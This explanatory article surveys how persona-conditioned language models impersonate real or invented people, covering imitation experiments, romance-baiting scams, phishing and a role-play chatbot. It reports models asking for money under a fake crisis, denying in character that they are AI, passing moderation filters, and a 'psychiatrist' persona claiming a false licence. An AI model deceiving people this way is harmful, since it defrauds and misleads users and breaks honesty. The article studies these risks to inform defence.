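# Impersonation and sexualised misuse of persona-conditioned language models

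## How a model takes on a persona, and who can be harmed

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which words are likely to come next. When told to reply as a particular person, it usually does. That person, called the persona, may be a named individual, an invented character, or a member of a profession or social group. A model whose replies follow from a persona is a persona-conditioned model. *From Persona to Personalization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, lists emotional companions, video games, personal assistants and digital copies of individuals among the uses of such models.

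The same ability can be used for impersonation and sexualised misuse. Impersonation means presenting a persona so that someone believes it is the real person or has a status it lacks, such as a medical licence. An attempt to do this counts even if it fails. Sexualised misuse means using a persona for sexual content about a real person who has not consented, or about a minor.

Language models gain the ability to take on personas from their ordinary training. Before a model becomes a chatbot, its developers train it to continue all sorts of documents, and Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that doing this well requires imitating the people in them. Continuing a speech by Barack Obama requires some internal model of him, and continuing a forum thread requires modelling the goals, tempers and writing styles of the people arguing in it. Later training refines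 one of these characters into the helpful assistant that most users meet. The three researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and they are unsure how complete their account is. If it is roughly right, the polite default is itself a persona, and a user who asks for a different one is replacing one character with another.

### From one sentence to ten years of messages

The easiest way to give a model a persona is to write it into the prompt, the text the model receives before it replies. Chen and colleagues give "You are a mathematician" as an example of a prompt that is enough. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (2024), another survey, calls this the predominant approach because it is simple, works well and needs no training.

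Anthropic's *Give Claude a role*, an older page of developer documentation, shows how much a few words can change a model's reply. One prompt gave Claude the role of a kindergarten teacher and asked it to explain briefly to the class why the sky is blue. Claude said that blue light gets "bounced all around" by tiny gas molecules and compared the sky to a big colourful painting. A second prompt changed only the job, to graduate physics professor. Claude then named Rayleigh scattering, explained that molecules scatter shorter wavelengths more efficiently, and also accounted for red sunsets. The two replies agreed on the physics but differed in vocabulary, tone and assumed audience. Anthropic's current guidance, *Prompting best practices*, recommends putting such a role in the system prompt, a standing instruction from the developer that people using the finished product don't ordinarily see.

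Chatbot platforms let users write the instruction by filling in a form. On Character.AI, the form has four fields: a name, a description, a tagline and a greeting. *Personas Evolved* (Desai, Dubiel and colleagues, 2025) describes this form and reports that the platform's ready-made personas included a best friend, a boss and specific adult film stars. According to *character book*, the platform's guide for creators, a character's replies also depend on the ratings that users give in conversation, the user's own "persona" and the conversation so far. The guide uses "persona" to mean a description of the user, which illustrates Desai and colleagues' complaint that people in the field use "persona", "agent" and "character" interchangeably.

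A private person is harder to copy because the training data will contain little or nothing of theirs, so the operator has to supply the material. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a copy of the paper's lead author using retrieval, a method that looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. He exported 434,085 messages, sent and received between 2013 and 2024 on six services from iMessage to Tinder. Software split them into passages of 500 tokens (words or pieces of words). When a new message arrived in the test chat, the system found the 50 passages closest in meaning to the conversation and added them to the prompt. The prompt also included the results of a 120-question personality test, notes on his vocabulary and typing habits, and a 2,400-word autobiography he had written in an hour. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro then wrote the reply, and the chat program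 paused before typing it out at 40 words a minute, as a person might. Each call to the model cost 3.9 cents.

The prompt contained instructions to write like this man and to avoid bullet points and other assistant habits. The purpose was to test whether the man's friends could tell the model's writing from his, but the prompt didn't mention deceiving anyone, so a company screening it for bad intentions would have found none.

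The lead author consented to being copied, but he had sent only 38.9 per cent of the messages in the archive, which covered conversations with 2,949 other people. He removed names and filtered out sensitive conversations before anything reached Google's service, but a less scrupulous operator could skip these steps. As Wellyanto and colleagues note, commercial assistants now connect to personal message archives too, and the strongest public objection to one such release was made on behalf of the correspondents who had never agreed to it.

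Fine-tuning is the most laborious method because the operator changes the model itself, training it further on examples of the persona's conversation. Chen and colleagues rate this as highly effective, but it requires preparing data and repeating the training for every new persona. Prompting avoids the training, but everything has to fit into the limited length of text that a model can take in at once. Wellyanto and colleagues review earlier studies that disagree on which method works best. In one, fine-tuning outperformed prompting. In another, fine-tuning captured a person's everyday chat style better than retrieval did, while retrieval did better on opinions and preferences.

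### Who the persona is

Chen and colleagues sort personas by the data behind them. Demographic personas, which include occupations, draw on what a model has learned about a group. Character personas cover celebrities, historical figures and fictional people. Individualised personas draw on one person's own records. This classification is useful to an engineer deciding what data to collect, but it puts a living actress, who can object to how she is portrayed, in the same category as Hermione Granger, who is fictional. When assessing harm, it helps to ask which real person, if any, the persona is based on. That person is called the target.

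| Kind of persona | Example | Is there a target? |
|---|---|---|
| Living private person | A colleague, copied from old messages | Yes |
| Public figure | A film star or a serving politician | Yes, and the model may need no extra data |
| Dead person | Albert Einstein | Yes, but one who can no longer agree or object |
| Invented person | A recruiter with a made-up name and career | No |
| Professional role | A physician | No, though the persona lays claim to a status |
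| Fictional character | Hermione Granger | No, unless the character is a real person thinly disguised |
| Social group | A nonbinary person | No single one |

An invented person differs from a fictional character because the other party can't be expected to know that the person isn't real. Readers of Harry Potter know that Hermione does not exist, but someone who gets a message from an invented recruiter may have no way to check. A look-alike character falls between fiction and imitation because an operator presents it as fictional but keeps the traits that identify a real person.

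Personas of dead people raise a separate difficulty. Desai and colleagues mention a symposium at which an Einstein persona joined three human experts on a panel, and it is hard to see who was harmed. In *Digital Doppelgangers*, Methuku and Myakala (2025) distinguish copies of living people from what they call generative ghosts, which imitate the dead and mostly serve mourners. Operators can build either kind from public traces without asking anyone, but when the person is dead, only relatives are left to complain.

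One persona can also belong to several kinds at once. Chen and colleagues give the example of a Socrates who tutors a student in philosophy. He is an ancient Greek philosopher, a particular historical man, and a persona that adapts to the student over the lessons.

### Target, operator, interlocutor

*Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022), written before ChatGPT's release, gives the most useful account of the people involved. Researchers had already trained chess programs to play like particular human players, and McIlroy-Young and colleagues expected the same for conversation. They defined a mimetic model as an algorithm trained on data from a specific individual to simulate what that individual would do in new situations. Unlike most deepfakes, which are manipulated recordings with fixed content, a mimetic model can answer follow-up questions.

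The 2022 framework distinguishes the target, the creator who builds the model, the operator who uses it, and the "interactor" who engages with it. On a chatbot platform the same person often builds and runs the model, so "operator" can refer to whoever sets up and runs the persona. In text conversation the interactor is the interlocutor. The framework's definition refers to training, but the parties are the same when the operator uses a prompt or retrieval instead. The framework doesn't cover personas without a target, such as an invented recruiter, which involve only an operator and an interlocutor.

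The roles can fall to one person or to several. Someone who sets up a persona of a film star and talks to it in private is both operator and interlocutor, and knows that a machine is replying. In a scam, the operator and interlocutor are different people, and only the operator knows that a machine is replying. McIlroy-Young and colleagues give the example of phishing, in which an attacker poses as a trusted party, and point out that a mimetic model could keep up the pose through a long exchange.

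The target and the operator may also be the same person, as when someone has a model answer email in their own style. Consent is then hardly an issue, but disclosure matters because the recipient of a warm thank-you note might value it less after learning that the supposed author didn't write it.

### Four harms that can occur separately

Public discussion tends to run the possible wrongs together. There are four, with different victims:

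- Deceiving the interlocutor: a made-up suitor on a dating site, with a model writing the messages, persuades a lonely man to send money.
- Using the target without consent: a man rehearses a first date by talking to a model of the woman he is about to meet.
- Sexualising the target: a singer licenses a chatbot of herself to answer fans, and a user steers it into sexual talk that she never agreed to.
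- Misrepresenting a group: a request for a nonbinary person's comment on reading guitar music produces a little speech about gender.

The suitor imitates no real person, and the fraud works just as well without sexual conversation. The man rehearsing his date knows he is talking to software, and nothing sexual need occur. Consenting to an imitation does not mean consenting to every use of it, so the singer was harmed even though she had agreed to be imitated and her fans knew they were talking to software. The guitar comment has no target. Real cases often combine several of these harms, but a remedy for one may not address the others. For example, an "AI" label would have helped the lonely man but not the singer.

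Deception is the easiest of the four to condemn. Using a target without consent, when nobody is fooled, is more contested, and the rehearsed date (an example from McIlroy-Young and colleagues) shows why. People already ask a friend of the other person what to talk about, and chess players study their opponents' published games. A model differs partly in allowing unlimited attempts. Finding out about someone ordinarily means revealing something of oneself, but a model lets its user learn without doing so. It may also reveal patterns that no friend would notice. McIlroy-Young and colleagues add that the advantage is greater when the target does not know, and doubt that using only public data settles the question of consent. These are good reasons to think the woman has a complaint, though they matter much more in courtship than in chess.

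They leave open the harder question of what harm a real person suffers when others abuse a model of them, such as when students become abusive towards an online course's model of a human teaching assistant. The question is sharper for private sexual role-play with a persona of a real person, because there may be no audience and the target may never find out.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues argue that deception and damage to reputation become more serious as a model imitates a person more accurately, a property they call fidelity. People blame the software for a poor copy's blunders, but they treat a good copy's blunders as evidence about the person. Groups can be harmed in the same way if many models of different individuals share a bias and observers mistake it for a trait of the people being modelled. Sexual use depends much less on fidelity, because a crude imitation that would fool nobody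 can still be given a woman's name and used for sexual conversation.

### Context, model, persona, topic

In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) proposed four dimensions for describing any simulation by a language model. Context is where and when the imagined scene takes place, and includes the wording of the prompt. Model is the language model that produces the text. Persona is the type of person or specific individual whose opinion or action the simulation is supposed to reproduce. Topic is what the simulation is about. The prompt sets the context, persona and topic, but the model is chosen separately.

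The guitar example comes from their experiments. They had the model continue a sentence announcing that a nonbinary person had posted a comment on the subject to an online forum. Filled in, the four dimensions are:

| Dimension | In this simulation |
|---|---|
| Context | A comment on an online forum |
| Model | GPT-4, made by OpenAI |
| Persona | A nonbinary person |
| Topic | How to read guitar music |

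One reply, which Cheng and colleagues picked at random, described an "empowering journey" and an accepting community of guitarists but didn't discuss reading music. With only the persona changed, to "man", a reply praised a guide's step-by-step explanations and reported more confidence with sheet music. Cheng and colleagues call the first kind of reply a caricature because it exaggerates the persona's distinguishing traits at the expense of a real response to the topic, and most of their paper is about measuring this. In one sentence of their ethics statement, they add that people might agree never to simulate certain topics, personas and contexts.

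The same four dimensions (context, model, persona and topic) can describe the singer's chatbot. When a user moves the topic from touring to sex, the persona and model stay the same. If someone takes the chatbot off its labelled fan page and uses it to send texts from an unknown number, the context changes, and the recipient may believe that the singer wrote them. The dimensions do not include her consent, so two conversations could match on all four even if she had agreed to only one of them.

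## Experiments on passing for a particular person

Whether someone would take those texts for the singer's own depends partly on how well they know her. A fan can compare them with interviews and lyrics, while her sister has years of messages. The best-known experiments on machine imitation use strangers as judges because they test only whether a program can pass for human. In *Identity from the Outside*, Brunet (2026) distinguishes this general human-likeness from resemblance to a particular person, and argues that a program can have a lot of one without the other.

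There is now little doubt that language models can seem human in conversation. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), participants chatted with a single partner for five minutes. They judged GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time, real people 67 per cent, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 22 per cent. In a later experiment by the same researchers, interrogators chatted with a person and a model at once and had to decide which was the person. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that they chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73 per cent of the time when its prompt described a character with a particular style of writing, and 36 per cent of the time without that persona. The character was invented, so the experiment did not test whether a model could pass for a particular real person. Undergraduates were slightly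 better at identifying the person than people recruited online, possibly because they could quiz each other about their campus.

Interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, so they noticed a real difference between the two but usually drew the wrong conclusion from it. Brunet measures how well judges tell them apart with a "distinguishing advantage", |2 × accuracy − 1|, which is 0 for a judge who is right half the time and 1 for a judge who is always right or always wrong. The interrogators facing GPT-4.5 were right 27 per cent of the time, which gives 0.46.

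### The Personal Imitation Game

Wellyanto and colleagues built their copy of the lead author to test fidelity, using a game with three players who know one another. An interrogator, a target and an impersonator discuss a set problem in a text chat, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. The target writes naturally and the impersonator tries to pass for the target. The interrogator knows the target's name but sees the other two players only as X and Y, and has ten minutes to decide which is the target. The rules forbid unrelated personal questions, because asking about last year's birthday present, for example, would identify the target at once. A correct guess earns the interrogator and the target $5 each, and a wrong one earns the impersonator $10.

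Ten groups of three friends first played without a machine. Everyone took each role once, making 30 rounds, and the interrogators found the target in 17 of them, about what guessing would produce. How close the friends were had no obvious effect. The closest group never identified the target, while the two next closest always did. Wellyanto and colleagues suggest that close friends are better at spotting an imitation but also at producing one.

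The researchers then tested the retrieval-based copy. Twenty friends of the author, who had known him for two to 13 years, came in pairs and played three rounds. Nobody told them that a machine would take part. In the first round, the copy took the author's place while one friend imitated him and the other asked the questions, so neither candidate was the real author. The second round was a decoy with only human players. In the third, each friend separately had to choose between the author and the copy, believing that the copy was the friend he had come with.

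| Choice facing the interrogator | Result | 95% confidence interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real target or human impersonator (baseline) | Target picked in 17 of 30 | 39–73% | 0.58 |
| The copy or a friend, both posing as the author | Copy picked in 7 of 10 | 40–89% | 0.34 |
| The real author or the copy | Author picked in 13 of 20 | 43–82% | 0.26 |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if every interrogator had chosen by tossing a coin. Ten tosses split seven to three or more unevenly about a third of the time, so seven wins out of ten are weak evidence that the copy was more convincing than a friend. To reach the usual 5 per cent threshold, the copy would have needed nine wins out of ten, and the real author 15 out of 20.

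The last row leaves open whether friends can tell the copy from the author, because the interval runs from 43 to 82 per cent. At the top end, friends would recognise the author four times out of five, and at the bottom end they would choose the copy slightly more often than not. On Brunet's measure, their advantage could be anything from 0 to 0.64. If friends can in fact pick out the author 65 per cent of the time, an experiment with 20 rounds would fail to reach the 5 per cent significance threshold about three times in four. Wellyanto and colleagues therefore treat their rates as suggestive and present the game as their main contribution.

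The design also makes the two machine results hard to compare. By the third round, both friends had read the copy's messages, and half of the friends had spent a round imitating the author. The author answered two chats at once, while each instance of the copy handled one. He had also helped design the experiment and chosen the judges from among his friends.

At the end of each session, before revealing the deception, the researchers asked whether any player might have been an AI. Six of the 20 said they had been suspicious. The leading question could have created some of this suspicion, and the researchers had no all-human group to show how many people would have answered yes when no AI was present. The other 14 reported no suspicion after spending up to 20 minutes in chats with a machine posing as a friend.

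### What gave the copy away

The copy reproduced the author's style but overdid it. One friend noticed too many emojis, another saw "Yo bruh" three times in the same format, and a third remarked that the author says "let's gooooo" at the end of a conversation, not near the beginning. This resembles the caricatures that Cheng and colleagues found in simulations of social groups, though here the model exaggerated one man's habits. Even so, five of the seven friends who chose the copy over the author said they had relied on writing style.

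The copy did not disagree with people. When one friend called the other player incompetent, it did not react, although the author "would've pushed back". Others found it less proactive than he is, or complained that it summed up everything so far in one tidy paragraph. This may be partly because the prompt told the model to stay on topic. The model's default behaviour is another likely cause, since the researchers found the personality scores useful mainly for offsetting its politeness.

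The copy also made little use of experiences the author had shared with his friends. When a friend had to choose between the author and the copy, the friend recognised the author because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party. The copy had the same exchange but made no use of it. Elsewhere it brought up the Temple of Dendur, an exhibit in a New York museum, and left a friend wondering whether the author had ever been to New York.

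A copy's tone also depends on which messages it draws on. An early version that drew only on the author's WhatsApp chats, mostly with family, was polite and reserved, while one that drew only on his Tinder messages was aggressively flirty. People write differently to different recipients, so a copy that accurately imitates how the target writes to a lover can be quite wrong for a colleague. An operator who has only the target's intimate messages could expect an intimate persona.

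### Training a model on someone's messages

*IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning with prompting, using 12 targets and 114 judges who already knew them. In each three-minute chat, a judge talked to either the target or a model, then had to say which it was. Unlike the author's friends in the imitation game, these judges knew that they might be talking to a machine, and they could ask whatever they liked. All the models in the table had access to memories of the target's life, which software had summarised from past messages.

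| Who wrote the messages | Chats in which judges said "human" |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 5% |
| o1, prompted | 13% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on 500 examples | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on 4,000 examples | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on the full set | 44% |
| The real person | 71% |

The 44 per cent score should be compared with 71 per cent rather than 100, because the judges took their own friends and relatives for machines in 29 per cent of chats. The gap is substantial, but the best copy came from a small model that anyone can download, and the computing cost less than $5. The prompted models were far larger but did worse, mostly because they sounded too polished and enthusiastic. The fine-tuned models would instead suddenly change the subject or reverse an opinion. Removing the memories lowered the best score only to 42 per cent,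 a difference well within the margin of error, so the copy's success seems to have depended mostly on style.

Shi and colleagues found that judges who often texted the target were better at detecting a copy, as were those with more experience of AI. Closeness to the target had no significant effect, and siblings and good friends who rarely texted the target struggled. This makes sense if style is the main cue, because a brother who mostly telephones knows little about how his sister punctuates her texts.

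Asking outright whether the other party was an AI worked poorly, because the models denied it in character. Asking where they were, or what they had thought of the Super Bowl halftime show, reliably exposed them, because they had no information about recent events or their supposed surroundings. The halftime question is now less reliable, since a model with web search can look up the show. But such a model still cannot describe the view from the target's window unless the operator supplies it.

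Shi and colleagues also tested whether the models would use a persona to ask for money. Many refused a direct request, but all of them eventually took part in at least one financial deception scenario. In one example, a Claude persona wrote to a "mom" about a car crash, a concussion and more than $2,000 in medical bills.

### Friends and strangers

Because both experiments relied on judges who knew the target, neither could measure how much that knowledge helps. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared friends with strangers. The researchers used about ten years of a volunteer's private messages to build five copies of the volunteer on one small model, Qwen2.5-7B. One copy used fine-tuning alone, two looked up old messages in different ways, and two combined lookup with fine-tuning. The volunteer and every copy answered 60 prompts, half of them small talk and half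 about personal opinions. Judges then ranked the six unlabelled replies to each prompt by how likely each was to be the volunteer's. Seven judges had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years, and five were strangers who had read a short profile.

The strangers preferred one of the copies to the volunteer's own replies (p = 0.00000005), while the friends preferred the real replies to even the best copy (p = 0.006). The strangers' favourite looked up memories but had no fine-tuning, and the friends ranked copies of that kind lowest. Memory lookup gave these copies the volunteer's opinions, but without fine-tuning they lacked the volunteer's voice, which only the friends knew.

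One prompt was about whether the volunteer preferred big cities or the slower life of small ones. The volunteer chose big cities and gave a one-sentence reason. The copy that the strangers favoured produced an answer that also leaned towards big cities, but included an occasional wish to slow down and enjoy a small town. That answer is plausible to someone who has never met the volunteer.

The difference between friends and strangers fits the rest of the evidence, but an experiment with one volunteer and 12 judges is a thin basis for estimating its size. The very small p-values come from many rankings by the same few people, so they don't show how five other strangers would have judged the replies. The judges also read only single replies, so the experiment didn't test whether a copy would contradict itself over a longer exchange.

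The evidence is better for public figures, because the public has some idea of how they talk. *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2026) used 520 answers that 112 politicians, journalists and other panellists had given on the BBC's *Question Time*. GPT-4 Turbo answered the same questions in the role of the same panellists, given only the first paragraph of each person's Wikipedia article. A representative sample of 948 British adults, who did not know that AI was involved, rated the imitations as more authentic than the real answers. The effect was large when people saw one answer at a time and weak when they compared the two side by side.

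The raters gave lower marks to real answers attributed to the wrong speaker, so they weren't accepting everything. But they didn't mark the model down for its style, even though its answers hardly ever contained phrases like "I think" and often repeated the wording of the question. The comparison favours the model in one respect, because the panellists were speaking live on television and the model was writing. Readers may find a tidy paragraph more typical of a politician than a transcript of what the politician said.

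### Sounding like someone and predicting them

A convincing imitation can still get the target's views wrong. Raters found that about half of the imitated *Question Time* answers differed in content from the originals. Herbold and colleagues examined 50 of these mismatched pairs and found 13 in which the model took a different position from the real speaker. If that rate holds across the whole set, the model did so in roughly one answer in eight. How authentic an answer seemed was almost unrelated to whether its content matched the original.

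Researchers who want to replace survey respondents with simulations have studied prediction more directly. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" of people who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. They then ran 19 new studies in which they asked each person and their twin the same questions. The studies covered 164 outcomes, from attitudes toward hiring algorithms to willingness to share a news story.

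Accuracy was 1 minus the average gap between the two answers, as a fraction of the answer scale. The twins scored 0.748, and random answers scored 0.629. The same model scored 0.734 with no personal information and 0.746 with only 14 demographic facts, which was not statistically different from the full twins' score. Hundreds of answers about an individual therefore added almost no accuracy beyond a short demographic description.

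The twins did somewhat better at ranking people. For each outcome, Peng and colleagues checked whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did too. The average correlation was 0.197, against 0.145 for the demographic version, but a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation between people. Ranking can also improve without accuracy improving. For example, if two people would answer 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale and their twins answer 3 and 5, the twins have the order right but are each one point off.

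These results look much worse than those in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, for which Park, Zou and colleagues simulated 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews. They reported 85 per cent accuracy on a standard social survey, relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers. They also reported a much higher correlation, but calculated it across one person's answers to different questions, whereas Peng and colleagues calculated it across different people's answers to one question. Park and Zou's method tends to give higher correlations because most people agree that some statements are true and others false. A simulation that gave everybody the typical answers would therefore correlate fairly well with nearly anyone, but would be useless for telling one person from another.

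The twins' errors also resemble those in the imitation game. Their answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to the generic model's answers than to those of the people they represented. A personal archive seems to change how the model talks more than it changes its opinions and temperament, which would explain why a copy can use the right emojis but never argue back. This is a problem for the target, because people will hold a copy's blunders against the person it imitates as long as it sounds like them.

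### Who is at risk

The people easiest to fool know of the target but are not used to the target's messages. Examples are a voter reading a politician's supposed remarks, a new employee hearing from the head of the company, and a relative who keeps in touch by telephone. Someone who texts the target every day has a better chance of spotting an impostor. That advantage is smaller in ordinary life than in these experiments, where the judges knew they had an impostor to find. As Wellyanto and colleagues point out, people normally assume that others are who they claim to be. Someone faced with a demand for money is also unlikely to study the sender's punctuation.

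Public figures are the most exposed, since one paragraph from an encyclopedia was enough to persuade the public. Private people have some protection because an operator needs their messages, but everyone they have written to has some of them. A small model fine-tuned on five hundred examples matched the best prompted model, and a former partner could easily have more examples than that. Wellyanto and colleagues propose a takedown procedure for unauthorised copies, which depends on the target finding out about them.

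The models that imitated particular people in conversation, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, all date from 2024. Google has since withdrawn the version of Gemini used in the imitation game, so nobody can repeat that experiment exactly. Newer models are not necessarily better at predicting individuals, since neither GPT-5 nor Gemini 3 Pro beat the older GPT-4.1 when Peng and colleagues tested them. They may be better at conversation, because the faults that friends noticed were mostly repetition, pacing and excessive agreement, which look easier to fix than a lack of information about the target. Friends may therefore no longer do as well as they did against the 2024 models. They might do better over weeks, when a copy has more chances to make mistakes, but none of these conversations lasted more than 15 minutes.

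## Scams and false credentials: personas of people who do not exist

The friends who recognised the real person in those experiments had years of shared history to draw on. An invented person has no history to check, and romance fraud exploits this because the victim can only judge whether the story is consistent and the other party seems sincere.

In a romance-baiting scam, someone befriends or courts a stranger by text for weeks and then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Criminal syndicates run many of these scams from compounds in Southeast Asia, where they hold trafficked workers under threat of violence. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed five victims and 145 insiders, including 115 low-level scammers, most of whom had been trafficked. One survivor had played a successful woman in her thirties who worked in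 the beauty industry and longed for love. The scammers picked that industry because most men wouldn't ask much about it, and because it made her look too well off to want their money.

The work has three stages. First, workers message strangers in bulk and drop those who have little money or seem wary. They then spend weeks winning the trust of the rest. Finally, they hand these targets over to senior staff, who extract the money. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 per cent worked on the first two stages. Their work consists almost entirely of scripted text conversation, so it is the part a language model could most easily take over.

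All 34 scam insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT every day. Workers used it to polish drafts, translate messages into languages they did not speak, and write replies based on a victim's chat history. Fewer than 35 per cent described more ambitious uses, such as one worker running several model-written chats at once. Nobody reported a model handling the trust-building stage alone. Insiders said the main obstacle to wider use was that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for a model.

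A victim of these scams was therefore usually talking to a person who had a model's help. The researchers found interviewees through charities and survivor networks, so the interviews can't show how common each practice is across the industry. The cost comparison may also have changed since 2025. Gressel and colleagues expect falling prices to lead to full automation of the first two stages, but they expect people to keep control of the last, where a mistake could waste weeks of work.

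### A week of messages from a machine

Gressel and colleagues tested whether a model could win trust without human help. They recruited volunteers for what they described as a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One partner was a person and the other a language model, but the volunteers believed both were people. Twenty-two of the 32 volunteers who began the study finished it.

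The model's persona was either a 31-year-old freelance software engineer from Mumbai or a 33-year-old social media consultant from Delhi, whichever was the opposite gender to the volunteer. The human partners had similar personas. All partners followed a seven-day plan based on scam playbooks, but kept the conversation platonic.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the messages to the volunteer. A program around it split long replies into short messages, added small typos, delayed answers and stayed offline overnight. The program also restarted conversations after long silences and gave the model summaries of previous days so that its replies could refer to what the volunteer had said. These additions addressed the polished writing and passivity that had exposed models prompted to imitate real people in earlier experiments.

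On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless phone app, which stood in for the fake investment platform of a real scam. The volunteers then filled in questionnaires about how much they trusted each partner.

| Measure | Result | p |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional trust | Higher for the model | 0.004 |
| Felt connection | Higher for the model | 0.020 |
| Reliability | Higher for the model | 0.076 |
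| Trust in online communication | Higher for the model | 0.085 |
| Overall trust | Higher for the model | 0.007 |
| Installed the app | 46% for the model, 18% for the person | Not given |

The model's advantage was clearest in warmth. Volunteers sent it between 70 and 80 per cent of their messages, and one called it "a very good listener". Its constant availability and attention probably explain some of this, and an automated scam would have both.

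The app result is weaker than it looks. The percentages correspond to about ten and four of the 22 volunteers. Every volunteer received both requests, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many installed both apps. The difference passes the usual 5 per cent significance threshold only if all four people who installed the human partner's app also installed the model's. If even one did not, the p-value rises to at least 0.07. The model also recommended a productivity app while the person recommended a puzzle app, and some people would install one but not the other no matter who asked.

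The human partners came from a university and had six hours of training, whereas a scam worker in a compound may have months of practice and faces violence for missing a quota. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) cites the 46 and 18 per cent figures as direct evidence that generative AI "already outperforms human operators" at building trust and securing compliance. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that a model can outdo briefly trained amateurs at winning trust from people who have agreed to chat. Most people who receive an unexpected text from a stranger have not agreed to chat, and installing a free app risks far less than investing savings.

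The experiment is better evidence that a model can keep up an invented identity for a week. Some volunteers had doubts, usually because their partner seemed to know so much, but nearly all of them decided it was human. One volunteer asked her partner whether he was using AI to answer her. The model replied that he was typing between work projects, and she believed it. When the model forgot a volunteer's name, it apologised for being forgetful, and the volunteer accepted the apology.

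After the researchers revealed that one partner had been a machine, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified it. Hindsight, which Gressel and colleagues give as the explanation, could have led so many people to the right partner only if the two had differed noticeably. On Brunet's distinguishing measure, 20 correct answers out of 22 gives 0.82, well above the 0.46 for GPT-4.5's interrogators. The volunteers had seen signs of a machine all week but had no reason to interpret them that way before the researchers' disclosure.

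Asking the model whether it was an AI would not have helped. Gressel and colleagues gave the persona's instructions to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, and asked each model five questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times each. None of the 300 replies disclosed that the speaker was an AI. In the main experiment, a single sentence telling the model not to disclose this had been enough to stop it from doing so.

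Software that screens messages did no better. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to generate 250 week-long romance-baiting conversations and ran them through three moderation tools. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.6 per cent of a comparison set of tax scams but only 2 per cent of the romance conversations. OpenAI's tool flagged 18.8 per cent of the romance conversations, but for the wrong reasons, such as mistaking a friendly joke for harassment. The test put OpenAI's and Google's tools at a disadvantage, since both look mainly for abusive language. It was also artificial, because a model had written the conversations. Still, a filter that checks one message at a time has little to detect, because a kind message from an invented suitor contains nothing objectionable in itself.

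### Personas in a single email

Phishing relies on a much briefer deception, often a single email that asks the reader to click a link, pay a bill or give up a password. Spear phishing uses details about a particular person to target them. A language model can write such emails cheaply and in large numbers. The survey *Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment that used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write phishing messages aimed at more than 600 British members of parliament.

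The evidence is less clear on whether these emails work better than human-written ones. The same survey reports a 2024 study in which model-written emails posing as internal company messages were as effective as those by communications professionals. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on model-written phishing, reports that readers were less suspicious of model-written emails in some studies, but that human-written emails were more effective elsewhere. Even equally effective emails would help an attacker, who could tailor hundreds of them without hiring writers.

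*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared emails a model wrote using public social media data with real phishing emails from an archive. Participants rated the model's emails as more realistic on average (4.17 against 3.77) and less suspicious. Among the 35 model-written emails, those rated more personal tended to seem less suspicious (rank correlation −0.49), as did those with a more credible sender (−0.44). The persona and the personal details may therefore matter as much as the quality of the writing.

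The comparison favours the model because an archive of phishing contains only emails that somebody recognised as phishing. Participants also rated how suspicious the emails looked instead of deciding whether to click, and being asked about suspicion puts people on guard. Some of the model-written emails rated most suspicious were honey traps, which try to lure the reader with romance or sex. A stranger's advances are easy to distrust in a single email, which may be why romance scammers spend weeks on small talk first.

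Official fraud statistics can't show how often scammers use language models. American agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission and the FBI rely largely on victims' reports for their figures on impersonation and romance fraud. Victims can say what the other person claimed to be and how much they lost, but they rarely know whether a language model wrote the messages. Estimates based on the movement of money have the same gap. Gressel and colleagues cite a figure of more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency laundered through scam-linked accounts over four years, but that total doesn't separate out money stolen with the help of a language model. A rise in losses would therefore not show that models had caused it.

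### A psychiatrist called Emilie

Romance scammers intend to deceive, but users of a role-play platform can also encounter false claims from a persona that its creator meant only as a game.

In 2026, an investigator for the state of Pennsylvania opened a free account on Character.AI, where users have created more than 18 million characters. He searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, whose listing read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes their conversation. The investigator said he had been feeling sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. Emilie mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess him for medication, Emilie replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor".

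Emilie then claimed to have studied at Imperial College London, practised for seven years and registered as a psychiatrist in Britain. When asked about Pennsylvania, it said it was licensed there too and gave an invalid licence number, PS306189. By 17 April 2026 the platform had recorded about 45,500 interactions with Emilie. That figure counts interactions rather than people, and many of the users may have been playing along.

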